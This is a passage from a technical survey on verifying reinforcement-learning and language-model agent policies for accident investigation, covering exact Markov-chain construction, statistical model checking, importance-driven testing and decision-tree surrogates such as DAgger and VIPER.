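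These results no longer show what language models can do. In the November 2026 study, Gross had two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write out all the weights of small policy networks for the lake, a stock market and a taxi that carries passengers. All 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability of success in their task, which is 0.82 for reaching the goal on the lake.

The time per query is still a problem. Llama's chain for the stock market had 691 states and took 678 seconds, or about one second per state. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of the lake, or about 15 minutes per state. The 120,000 states of the car model would take 33 hours at one second per state and more than three years at 15 minutes per state. In such cases, an investigator does need a method that uses few queries.

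In the newer approach, a language model can write its policy into a small network in a few calls, and the analyst can then query the network with little computation. But this may not solve the problem, because the network may not act as the language model would if it received each state as a prompt. In the November study, the models also had to list sample states with the action they intended for each. In one run, the network that the program accepted chose the intended action in only 7 of 15 such states. In another, a repair that brought a network closer to the optimal actions made it violate a safety requirement it had previously met.

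Language models also choose their words at random. The software that ran the models did not provide the probabilities of the possible next words, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds to make the same prompt always give the same answer. A chain built this way describes the model with that seed, and if the deployed agent draws a new answer each time, its probability of causing the event may be different. An investigator using a cloud service may be unable to fix the answer. Gross notes that such services can give varying answers even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word.

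### Agents with memory

COOL-MC requires a policy that depends only on the current state. If an agent remembers something, the analyst has to add the contents of its memory to the state. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the construction for an agent with a finite set of memory states, known as a finite-state controller. Each state of the chain is a pair (s, n), where s is the state of the environment and n is the state of the memory. If z is what the agent observes in s, then

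P((s, n), (s′, n′)) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σ δ(a | n, z) · P(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over the actions a, δ is the probability of taking action a, and η is the probability that the memory changes to n′. Ten memory states could turn the car's 120,000 states into as many as 1.2 million.

Recurrent neural networks carry information from one step to the next as a list of real numbers, so they do not have a finite set of memory states. As Hudák and colleagues note, computing the exact value of such a policy is intractable in general, so researchers usually estimate it by simulation. Their own method instead fits a finite-state controller to the network's behaviour and checks the controller with Storm. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, had earlier extracted controllers by forcing the network's memory into a limited number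 of values. In both cases, Storm computes the controller's probability, which may differ from the network's.

Dividing the memory more finely soon takes too much computation. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the computation needed to discretize the memory grows exponentially with how many numbers it holds. A memory of 64 numbers, each rounded to one of three levels, has 3⁶⁴ possible states, or about 3 × 10³⁰.

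For a short scene, exact construction may still be possible, because the analyst only needs the memory contents that can arise in it. If every step has two possible outcomes and every history leaves a different memory, ten steps lead to 1,024 situations and twenty lead to about a million. The analyst would also need to know what was in the memory when the scene began, either from a log of it or from a recording of everything the agent had observed up to then. The same applies to a language model agent that keeps its earlier conversation in the prompt. The 2025 tool avoids this problem by writing a new prompt for every state.

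### Starting from the states on a trace

The construction normally starts from the model's initial state, but computing the intention quotient requires the agent's probability of the event from every state on the original trace and on each counterfactual trace. For the original trace, one run is enough if the investigator starts it from the trace's first state. The agent's actions led to every later state on the trace, so the construction will reach them all if the model is correct.

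Counterfactual traces do not have this property because they can include states that the agent would never reach. The investigator therefore has to run the construction from each state on the trace. The tool can store the results of its queries, so it needs to query each state only once, even if several runs reach it. The investigator can also combine all the runs into one by adding an artificial initial state that leads to each starting state with some probability. The sepsis model begins with such a state, which leads to the conditions in which patients arrive at the hospital.

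A network can behave well in every state of one chain and fail in states just outside it. Gross took six networks that completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them on a model with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and two with probability 0. The chain for two jobs ends when the second job is done, so it contained none of the states in which those two networks failed.

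### Simulating instead

Statistical model checking avoids the table altogether by estimating the agent's probability of the event from repeated runs, with a stated error and confidence.

Suppose the agent runs N times from state s, and the event occurs in a share p̂ of the runs, while its true probability is p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2Nε²)

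To keep this chance at or below δ, the investigator sets 2 · e^(−2Nε²) ≤ δ and solves for N:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Since ln 40 is about 3.689, N must be at least 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,445 runs per starting state. The number of states in the model does not appear in the formula, so simulation also works for models far too large to write out. Halving the error, however, takes four times as many runs.

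In practice, researchers often use far fewer runs. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, uses ten runs per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near one half. It recommends at least 100 runs for comparisons on single tasks, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points. These uncertainty estimates come from an approximation that requires roughly half as many runs as Hoeffding's inequality but is less reliable when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

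Gros and colleagues introduced "deep statistical model checking" for neural agents. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), they simulated an MDP of a simplified car race, used the network only to choose actions, and estimated properties from the runs. This still required an executable formal model of the race. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) recommends judging a trained network by simulation because a network that agrees with an expert in all but one state may still fall into a hole in that state.

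*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) uses independent test runs to certify how often a controller applies a neural network's proposals and how its costs compare with those of a conventional controller. Its guarantees are averages over randomly drawn starting states, but an accident investigator needs the probability from the particular states on a trace.

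*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies statistical model checking to a simulated population in which a language model controls one member. Because the outcome varied little between runs, 20 runs of 60 steps were enough for a 95 percent confidence interval no wider than 0.1. Those 20 runs took 8,917 seconds, and the same number without the language model took about 2 seconds. With the language model, 18,445 runs would take 95 days at the same speed.

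Investigating intent often takes fewer runs, because the quotient of a trace depends only on the average of the agent's probabilities over the states in the trace. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for this average, so about 18,445 runs in total, divided equally among the states, are enough to estimate it to within 0.01.

A verdict may need even less precision. In the car study, the quotient after 21 traces was 0.84, which is 0.09 above the threshold, and agency was 0.50. Only an error of at least 0.09 × 0.50 = 0.045 in the average probability could have changed the verdict. By the formula, 911 runs would have kept the error below that with 95 percent confidence. An investigator does not know this margin in advance, so would need somewhat more runs to allow for checking the result several times along the way.

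If each run takes 20 steps, 911 runs require about 18,000 queries, far fewer than the 120,000 needed to query every state in a single version of the car model. A language model that takes a second per answer would need five hours instead of 33. At an error of 0.01, simulation requires more queries than querying every state, because 18,445 runs of 20 steps take about 369,000. If the agent is deterministic and the investigator stores its answers, each state needs only one query, so simulation never takes more queries than building the chain.

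Simulation has a clear advantage over querying every state when the agent is random or has memory. If the agent's action probabilities cannot be read from its output, estimating one action's probability in one state to within 0.05 takes 738 queries by the same formula. A chain of 252 states, like the taxi's, would need about 186,000 queries before any model checking. A simulated run needs only one query per step, however random the agent is, and a recurrent network keeps its memory from one step to the next.

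Simulation can easily miss very rare events. The bridge maintenance policy exhausts its budget with a probability of about one in a million, which Gross could compute from the chain. In 18,445 simulated runs, the chance of seeing this at least once would be about 2 percent. Missing rare events matters less for the intention quotient, because an error of 0.01 has little effect when agency is large, and the quotient is already weak evidence when agency is tiny.

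Simulating the agent also doesn't reveal the best and worst policies it could have followed, so the investigator still needs the MDP to compute the highest and lowest probabilities. Researchers have also tried to estimate these probabilities by simulation. In the approach behind *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025), a program draws many policies at random, simulates each one and keeps the best. The sample may miss the true extremes. The estimate of agency would then be too low, and an agent more dangerous than every sampled policy would get a quotient above 1.

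A similar inconsistency can arise if the agent runs in a detailed simulator with camera images while the two extremes come from a simpler MDP. If the roads are a little more slippery in the simulator than in the MDP, a careful driver may hit the pedestrian more often than the MDP's minimum, and its quotient will rise even though its driving hasn't changed. An investigator can avoid this by running the agent in the MDP itself, but must then again produce an input for the network in every state the agent visits.

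## Querying only the states where the choice matters

Querying every reachable state produces many answers the analyst doesn't need, such as those for the hundred lead-up states in the invented example with two decisions. The partial translation that Cano Córdoba and colleagues ask for is most useful when the agent is slow to answer. The slowest language model that Gross and colleagues tested took 15 minutes per answer. At that rate an agent can answer about 670 queries in a week, so the analyst has to choose them well.

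In the thesis, Cano Córdoba suggests analysing only a "ball" of states within a certain distance of the event. This saves modelling effort, but distance doesn't reliably show which decisions matter. The last decision before a collision may make no difference, while slowing down much earlier could have prevented it. Pranger and colleagues' importance-driven testing instead uses the MDP to compute how much difference each decision can make. They designed it to test safety, but it uses the same model checker, Tempest, as the method for measuring intent, and Bettina Könighofer co-authored both.

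### How the algorithm chooses its queries

The algorithm takes an MDP, a deterministic policy, a safety property such as "never enter the lava", and the minimum probability with which the agent must satisfy that property. It then repeats these steps.

1. For every state, compute the highest and the lowest probability of satisfying the property, over all policies that agree with the network's answers so far. These are the optimistic and the pessimistic estimate.
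2. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate reaches the required minimum, and as unsafe if even its optimistic estimate falls short.
3. Stop if the two estimates are close enough in every state (within 0.05 in the experiments) or if the query budget has run out.
4. Otherwise, rank the states by importance and query the network in the highest-ranked ones.
5. In each of these states, delete every action from the MDP except the one the network chose, and return to step 1.

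To rank a state s, the algorithm first computes the optimistic estimate for each action a:

e(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · e(s′)

Here e(s′) is the optimistic estimate of the next state s′. The importance of s is the largest e(s, a) minus the smallest. The estimate assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after this decision, so a state is important if a bad choice there does damage that later safe choices cannot undo.

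Decisions that the agent could still correct therefore rank low at first. Suppose a car can avoid a pedestrian by braking at either of two points. The first point has an importance of zero because the car could still brake at the second, so the algorithm queries the second point. If the network accelerates there, the first point becomes more important in the next round because it is now the car's last chance to brake. Pranger and colleagues describe an unsafe region that grows this way around a hazard until it contains every state from which the agent behaves unsafely.

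The paper calls this selection of queries optimal because each round tests the decisions most critical for safety. It proves only that the algorithm terminates, not that it uses as few queries as possible. A state can rank first even if the agent never visits it.

### Why the bounds hold without querying every state

The network's policy is one of the policies that choose the same actions as the network in the queried states. Its probability of satisfying the property therefore lies between the lowest and highest probabilities among those policies. The pessimistic estimate already assumes the worst action in each remaining state, so the analyst doesn't need to guess what the network does there.

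Each answer can only rule out policies, so the pessimistic estimate never falls and the optimistic one never rises. If the analyst queries every state, only one policy is left and the two estimates are equal.

The guarantee requires an accurate MDP and an agent that always takes the same action in the same state. If the agent has memory or chooses at random, the algorithm may delete actions that the agent would take on another visit. Pranger and colleagues leave random policies to future work. If the network outputs its action probabilities, an analyst could presumably replace the actions in a queried state with their average, weighted by those probabilities, as in the exact construction for random agents.

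For very large models, Pranger and colleagues add an optional step that removes the guarantee. It groups important states with similar variables and similar ranks into clusters, randomly picks a fixed share of the states in each cluster, and runs the agent from those states for a number of steps. The whole cluster counts as unsafe if any run violates the property, and as safe otherwise.

A verdict of safe or unsafe for a cluster can be wrong for the states that weren't tested. If a cluster has 25 states, the agent behaves unsafely in one of them, and the analyst tests five, the chance of missing the unsafe state is 80 percent. Even a tested state can pass by luck if the outcome of a run is random. One failed run also marks the whole cluster unsafe, including 24 other states that may be safe. The results for clusters therefore no longer bound what the agent does.

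### Tests on grids, a drone and a ski slope

Pranger and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives. One used the same model and estimates but queried states in random order. The other, random testing, used no model. It ran the agent from random states and recorded any violations.

The smallest test was a 7 by 7 grid with a goal, lava, and slippery tiles around the lava. The agent could face four directions, which gave 196 states. The safety objective was to avoid the lava with certainty. For a network trained from a single starting state, querying 33 states (17 percent) was enough to classify all 196, of which 145 were safe and 51 unsafe. A second network, trained from random starting states, needed one round and was safe in every state where safety was possible.

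Querying the first network on states in random order required almost all 196 of them on average. This is expected if the 33 queried states were all necessary, because a random order would reach the last of them at about the 191st query on average. Random testing found only a few of the unsafe states.

In the second test, a drone had to fly between buildings in the wind with a probability of at least 0.95 of avoiding a collision. The model had 25,517 states, and Pranger and colleagues tested one policy for each of five wind levels. They found no avoidable unsafe behaviour at the three lower levels, but at the two higher levels they found 15 and 775 states in which the drone behaved unsafely although a safe option existed. Ranking by importance again reduced the number of queries, and it cut the total time from 1,793 to 269 seconds at the lowest wind level and from 4,016 to 2,422 seconds at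 the highest.

Random testing with 50,000 queries, about twice the number of states, produced 613 failed tests at the second-highest wind level and 1,120 at the highest. Those counts can include states from which no policy could have flown safely, and they don't show whether the untested states are safe. The drone experiment provides little evidence about neural networks because the policies came from earlier work that computed them specifically to be safe.

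A third test measured performance instead of safety. Two trained networks had to drive to the Sagrada Família through a simplified map of Barcelona with 426 states, without entering one-way streets from the wrong end. The ranking picked out the crossings, where a wrong turn adds the most time. The algorithm verified that one network drove optimally from every state in nine rounds of up to 15 queries, which covered at most about a third of the states. This took 9.8 seconds, about as long as querying the states in random order. The other network made wrong turns at several crossings, and random testing with 2,000 queries found about 13 states from which it failed.

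The largest model, of the Atari game *Skiing*, had about 2.2 million states. For this model, Pranger and colleagues grouped the states into clusters and tested 20 percent of the states in each. Clusters averaging 25 states reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. Larger clusters saved less, because each failed run counted against more states and so led to more tests around them. Clustering reduced the total time from 127 to 86 minutes, and the time spent running the agent from 36 to 8.5 minutes. The skier avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle, but this result is not guaranteed when clustering is used.

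These tests show that a minority of queries can be enough to judge a policy in every state. The 17 percent figure comes from a tiny grid, though, and may not hold for larger models.

### Bounding the intention quotient

Pranger and colleagues do not apply their estimates to intent, so the following is an inference from their method. Let plow(s) and phigh(s) be the lowest and highest probability of the event from state s, over all allowed policies that agree with the network's answers so far. The agent's own probability lies between them, so its intention quotient satisfies

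(plow(s) − pmin(s)) / σ(s) ≤ ρ(s) ≤ (phigh(s) − pmin(s)) / σ(s)

The analyst must compute the lowest probability pmin and the agency σ from the original MDP, before the algorithm deletes any actions. Otherwise the analyst would be comparing the agent with policies that already resemble it. For a trace, the analyst divides the sum of the numerators over all its states by the sum of the agencies.

Before the first query, the interval runs from 0 to 1. If agency is high enough, the analyst can stop as soon as the lower bound reaches the threshold for intentional behaviour or the upper bound falls to the threshold for non-intentional behaviour. They can also stop if the whole interval lies between the two thresholds. In that case, more queries on the same traces would not produce a verdict, so the analyst would need more counterfactual traces.

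If the analyst uses the event itself as the property in the invented example, s1 has an importance of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In s0, the event's probability is at most 0.72 after action a and at most 0.09 after action b, so the importance of s0 is 0.63. All other states have an importance of 0. The first query therefore goes to s1.

| Answers so far | Probability of the event from s0 | Quotient in s0 |
|---|---|---|
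| None | 0.01 to 0.72 | 0 to 1 |
| "Avoid" in s1 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.10 |
| "Hit" in s1 | 0.09 to 0.72 | 0.11 to 1 |
| "Hit" in s1, a in s0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| "Hit" in s1, b in s0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

If the network chooses "avoid", one query is enough, because the quotient is then at most 0.10 in every state where it is defined. This is below the car study's lower threshold of 0.25 wherever the trace starts. If the network chooses "hit", the interval is too wide for a verdict and the analyst needs a second query. More generally, if an event requires several dangerous choices in a row, one safe choice may be enough to show non-intentional behaviour, but showing intent may require querying every step.

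The analyst can also rank states by how much they affect the chance of *avoiding* the event, which is closer to the original safety test. The bounds stay the same, but s0 starts with an importance of only 0.07, because the ranking assumes that the agent will choose "avoid" in s1. Its importance rises to 0.63 once the network has chosen "hit" in s1.

Ranking by avoidance is safer when the agent can wait. Suppose a parked car can either stay still or drive at a pedestrian and hit them with probability 0.9. Ranking by the event gives this choice an importance of 0, because a car that waits could still drive at the pedestrian later. An algorithm that skips such states would never query the choice, so its bounds on the probability of a collision would stay at 0 and 0.9 even if the car always waits. Ranking by avoidance gives the choice an importance of 0.9.

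### Importance and agency

Importance measures the effect of a single decision, unlike agency, which covers everything the agent can still do. The hundred lead-up states in the example therefore have an importance of 0, even though their agency is 0.71. In the original MDP, a state's importance never exceeds its agency.

Pranger and colleagues want to judge the agent from every state in the model, whereas an accident investigator only needs the agent's probabilities of the event from the states on the traces. If the agent can reach a state from the traces with a probability of at most 0.001, its action there can change the probability of the event by at most 0.001, however highly the state ranks in importance. An investigator could therefore multiply each state's importance by the highest probability of reaching it from the traces, which the model checker can compute from the same MDP, and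 query the states with the largest products first. Querying in this order should reduce the number of queries further, but nobody seems to have tested it.

The bounds also hold only if the agent's own policy is in the allowed set, and checking this may require querying states that the ranking would skip.

### Rankings without a model

Importance-driven testing grew out of attempts to explain what a trained agent does. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) borrowed a technique programmers use to find the line of code causing a bug. They ran the agent many times and, in randomly chosen states, replaced its decision with a default such as repeating the previous action. They ranked a state high if runs tended to succeed with the agent's own decision there and fail with the default.

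The researchers tested the ranking by keeping the agent's decisions in the top-ranked states and using the default everywhere else. For balancing a pole on a cart, the agent's decisions in 31 percent of the states were enough to recover 90 percent of its performance, compared with 65 percent of the states under a random ranking. For the video game *Pong*, 21 percent were enough, compared with 79 percent under a random ranking. But in six of 23 Atari games, the method never reached 90 percent of the agent's performance. In the more complex games, the test runs had missed many of the states.

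A small share of states can still account for most of the agent's decisions. In *Demon Attack*, 20 percent of the states were enough, but the agent spent 98 percent of its steps in them.

Pouget and colleagues also compared a good and a bad policy for balancing the pole. The two policies agreed on 80 percent of actions in the top-ranked tenth of states and differed mostly in lower-ranked states. If this also holds for drivers, querying only the most important states may not be enough to tell a malicious car from a careless one. With the bounds of Pranger and colleagues, the interval would then stay wide, so the analyst would have to keep querying but would not reach a false verdict.

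Later work computed the ranking differently. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) estimates the average reward the agent loses when a random action replaces its decision. In twenty grids with lava, this worked about as well as the earlier ranking. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) groups states whose decisions jointly affect success. Scoring each state once is a problem when decisions matter only in combination, as with the two chances to brake. Pranger and colleagues therefore recompute the ranking after each round of answers.

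The earlier rankings need only a simulator, but they give no bounds. Pouget and colleagues assign the lowest possible score to any state their test runs never visit, while Pranger and colleagues assume the worst action in every state they have not queried. The second approach is safer for an investigator, because an accident may involve states that test runs rarely visit.

There is some evidence that few decisions matter for language model agents too. *CARL* (2025) examined a language model that answers questions by searching for information in several steps. Resampling its actions in 294 states from 70 tasks had almost no effect on the outcome in more than half of the states and a large effect in about a tenth. But measuring this effect requires several complete runs from each state, which takes far more queries than asking the agent once for its action. An investigator would need a way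 to find the important tenth with fewer queries, such as by using an MDP of the task.

Reusing tests also saves effort. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) looks for starting states that expose weaknesses in many agents instead of one. It keeps a state if at least one of a set of trained agents survives the next ten steps from it, and gives priority to states from which many of the others fail. It also sorts the states by the behaviour they produce, to keep the collection varied.

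In four small video games, 20 other agents failed tests selected with 15 agents at rates 5 to 23 percentage points higher than tests selected with one. In *Breakout*, when the candidate tests came from an existing tool that searches for one agent's failures, only 23.5 percent of the other agents failed tests selected with a single agent. Using more agents to select the tests made them harder, but with diminishing returns.

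Requiring that at least one agent passes serves a similar purpose to requiring agency, since we learn nothing about an agent from a test that no agent can pass. Betten and colleagues can only show that a test is passable by finding an agent that passes it, while a model checker can compute this from the MDP. The first round of the importance ranking does not depend on the agent, so an investigator with several versions of a car's software could start with the same queries for each. The tests of Betten and colleagues give a pass or a fail for each tested state but no bounds for the untested states.

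### The need for a full model

Importance-driven testing must compute its estimates over the whole MDP in every round, no matter how few queries it makes. It would therefore have failed for the 10 × 10 collision avoidance grid on Gross and colleagues' laptop, even though querying every reachable state succeeded there.

Measuring intent already requires the full MDP, and the extra computation is small for a model the size of the car study's. Each model-checking call takes under a second, so updating both bounds after every answer would add at most about two seconds per query, or about 42 seconds if the investigator updates all 21 versions of the model. That is negligible if the agent takes 15 minutes to answer. With an agent that slow, it makes sense to query one state at a time instead of in batches of 10 or 500, because each answer can change which state is worth querying next.

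With a fast network, the ranking takes longer than the queries it saves. On the small grid, importance-driven testing took 12.3 seconds, including 0.11 seconds to run the network. Running the network on almost every state took 0.41 seconds.

The number of queries the method would save in the car study is unknown. If it needed the same 17 percent as on the small grid, it would make about 20,000 queries, which would take under six hours at one second per answer but about seven months at 15 minutes. Simulation needed about 18,000 queries by the earlier estimate, so the ranking would save none by comparison unless the investigator also restricted it to states that matter for the traces.

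A partial translation also depends on the MDP and the event used to make it. If the MDP leaves out a second pedestrian, decisions that endanger that person may have an importance of zero, in which case the algorithm will not query them. If the investigator later asks whether the car meant to hit the parked truck, the recorded answers remain valid, but different decisions may matter and require new queries.

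## Fitting a simpler policy to the network's choices

Importance-driven testing determines the network's action in one state at a time, without assumptions about the other states. An analyst who assumes that the network acts similarly in similar states can generalise from a sample. They record the network's choices in some states, fit a simpler policy to those choices, and use this surrogate to choose actions in all other states. In the literature, the network is called the teacher.

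The usual surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state variables, such as "is the pedestrian less than 6 metres ahead?" Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which has an assigned action. A tree with ten leaves sorts all 120,000 states of the car model into ten groups, and every state in a group gets the same action.

### Why a small tree might be enough

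Counting the possible trees shows how much this can save. Suppose some tree with 30 questions matches the car's network exactly. There are 150 possible questions of the form "is this variable above that value?", where the variables are the car's position, the pedestrian's position and the car's speed. There are at most 4³⁰ tree shapes, 150³⁰ ways to choose the questions and 3³¹ ways to assign the actions, so there are at most about 10⁹⁸ such trees.

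Now draw n states at random and query the network in each. A tree that is wrong in more than a share ε of all states matches every answer with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Adding this up over the whole set of trees Π, and requiring the total to be at most δ, gives

n ≥ (ln |Π| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For an error of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, n is (226 + 3) / 0.01, or about 22,900 queries. The number of states does not appear in the formula. A second pedestrian would add 75 possible questions and raise n to about 24,100. For a table with a separate entry for each of the 120,000 states, ln |Π| is about 132,000, and n is far larger than the number of states.

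The saving requires a small tree that matches the network. On simple tasks, very small trees can at least perform as well as the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that a tree with a single question could balance a pole on a cart for as long as the network.

Trees are also much easier to verify. Each leaf covers a region with straight edges, so an analyst can reason about continuous positions and speeds without listing states. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs of a *Pong* player could shift before its action changed. This took under three seconds per state for a tree with 769 nodes. For a network, a specialised tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four of five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

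### Imitation from recorded pairs

The simplest way to fit a tree is plain imitation, also known as behaviour cloning.

1. Run the network in its environment and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Find the question that best separates the actions. The standard measure is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of recorded states with action k. It is 0 if all the actions are the same and 0.5 if half are "brake" and half "accelerate".
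3. Split the data by that question and repeat step 2 in each part, until the parts are pure or the tree reaches a size limit.
4. Give each leaf the most common action among its states.
5. Compare the tree with the network on pairs that were not used for fitting. The share of matching actions is the tree's fidelity.

A simpler policy can be fitted using only logs, provided they include the actions, because the analyst never has to choose a state. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) tried this in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, using 125,000 recorded state-action pairs from simulated cars crossing junctions. The cars followed handwritten rules that the learning program could not see. Even heavily pruned decision trees predicted more than 90 percent of the actions.

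Describing the situation by the angles and speeds of nearby cars, without the junctions, ruined the result. So did recording only on the smallest track, where too few arrangements of cars came up. An accident investigator could easily make either mistake, since logs contain only what the manufacturer chose to record on the roads the car happened to take.

A surrogate with high fidelity on recorded pairs can still behave differently from the network, because mistakes can compound. One mistake may lead it into states that the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the resulting loss. Let ε be the surrogate's error rate in the states the network visits, and let each of H steps incur a loss between 0 and 1. At each step, the surrogate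 has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake, which may affect up to H remaining steps. The total extra loss is therefore at most H²ε. With an error rate of 1 percent, the bound is 4 for a run of 20 steps and 400 for a run of 200 steps. The second bound is uninformative because the total loss over 200 steps can't exceed 200.

An investigator usually needs something easier, the probability that a single event happens. The chance that the surrogate and the network choose differently within H steps is at most Hε, so their probabilities of the event differ by at most Hε, as with the rare actions dropped from a random agent's policy. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the bound is 0.2. It grows only in proportion to the length of the run, but it is still loose and holds only for runs that begin where the recorded ones did.

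### Querying the network where the surrogate goes

Ross and colleagues designed the DAgger ("dataset aggregation") algorithm to teach the surrogate how to act after its own mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behaviour cloning with an added loop for collecting data.

1. Run the network, record its choices and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate in the environment.
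3. In every state it visits, query the network for the action it would have taken.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new surrogate to the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the surrogate that does best in a separate test.

For instance, if a tree steers the car too close to the kerb, the next round of data includes the network's choices there. The algorithm therefore has to query the network and can't rely on logs alone.

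The extra access allows a better bound. Let ε now be the error rate on the surrogate's own runs, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the network makes all later choices. The surrogate's extra cost is then at most uHε. If the network can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows with H instead of H².

This improvement may be slight for a collision. In the invented two-decision example, a single wrong "hit" in s1 raises the probability of the event from 0.1 to 0.9. So u is at least 0.8, and 0.8 × Hε is only slightly better than the Hε that plain imitation gives for a single event. The data DAgger collects may be more useful to an investigator than its bound. An analyst can start the runs in states from the counterfactual traces, so that the tree has examples there.

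Such examples can be collected with less effort by adding random noise to the network's actions while recording. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) did this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project on balancing a pole. The noise pushed the pole close to falling, so the recordings included the network's recoveries.

### Whether interaction saves samples

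The number of samples imitation needs depends on what counts as a sample. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, counted complete runs of the teacher. They showed that plain imitation can do as well as interactive methods like DAgger if it uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a surrogate more the lower the probability it gave the teacher's action. If the total reward stays within a fixed range, the number of runs needed does not grow with their length. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap in reward between surrogate and teacher did not grow with run length either.

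Their main results assume that the set of possible surrogates includes the teacher's exact policy. This is plausible when one network imitates another of the same design, but a small tree can rarely match a network in every state. We therefore can't tell from the finding whether interaction helps when the surrogate is a tree.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each state for which the teacher supplies an action as one sample. By this measure, an algorithm that queries the teacher on one state per round provably needs fewer samples than plain imitation, as long as mistakes are easy to recover from. In simulated robot control, interactive methods also performed better if a live query was given only modestly more weight than a recorded action.

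An investigator with a slow agent should count samples by state rather than by run, because a run of 200 steps may be one sample in the theory of Foster and colleagues but requires 200 queries to the agent. The proof in favour of interaction covers only recoverable mistakes, so it does not apply to the last metres before a collision, where recovery is impossible.

### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

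DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues changed this in an algorithm called VIPER, which runs the same loop but makes the tree concentrate on states where a wrong action is expensive. Each state gets the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the reward the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the loss from the worst possible choice. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected pairs in proportion to these weights.

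Some networks compute Q in normal operation. If a network outputs action probabilities instead, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q. VIPER's weight resembles the importance ranking of Pranger and colleagues, except that their ranking is based on the safest possible behaviour after the decision, while VIPER's weight is based on the network's own behaviour.

VIPER needed much smaller trees than DAgger in *Pong*. For a perfect score, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score one point lower, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger needed 3,459. The 769-node tree came from 800 games, played in 80 rounds of ten.

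In theory, the weighted error replaces the factor u in the bound, which becomes Hε plus a term that hardly grows with H. But the theory behind both algorithms requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that VIPER's tree-fitting step is a heuristic. The bound does not cover the finished tree, so an analyst has to test it.

The argument for the weighting uses an example that should concern investigators, because the surrogate that agrees with the teacher more often earns less reward. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. The teacher walks left and, one step before the end, turns down to collect a prize. A slightly smaller prize lies at the right-hand end. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the teacher in every state but one, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. Another that always walks right earns nearly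 the full reward, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere.

VIPER's measure ranks the surrogate that walks right higher, which is sensible for a controller. But if we want to know how likely the agent is to reach the left-hand prize, selecting a surrogate by either fidelity or reward gives the wrong probability, because the teacher reaches that prize with probability 1 and both surrogates reach it with probability 0.

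VIPER's weights also come from the agent's reward. If a driving agent's reward had no penalty for hitting a pedestrian, the choices that determine whether it hits one could receive little weight, and a small tree might leave them out. An analyst could instead weight states by their effect on whether the agent hits a pedestrian, using a ranking computed from the MDP.

### What recent surrogates optimise

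*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) is the closest recent work to the translation that Cano Córdoba and colleagues need. Farooq and Iqbal trained networks to steer a team of drones that exchange messages while capturing three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. For each drone, they fitted a decision tree by plain imitation to 100,000 pairs from 1,000 episodes, then translated the trees into the PRISM language for model checking.

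Farooq and Iqbal optimised their trees to match the networks' actions. The trees matched only 78.2 percent of actions on 20,000 other pairs when given the drones' raw observations. This rose to 97.9 percent for teams of five after they added calculated variables, such as the distance to the nearest target. However, the trees were no longer easy to read because each contained about 1,800 questions.

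To check whether the results also held for the networks, Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks for 10,000 episodes. The model of the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3 percent, and the networks collided in 0.2 percent of episodes. The rates of capturing all three targets differed more, at 43.8 percent for the trees and 48.2 percent for the networks. The collision figures were so close because only 7 percent of the disagreements occurred next to another drone.

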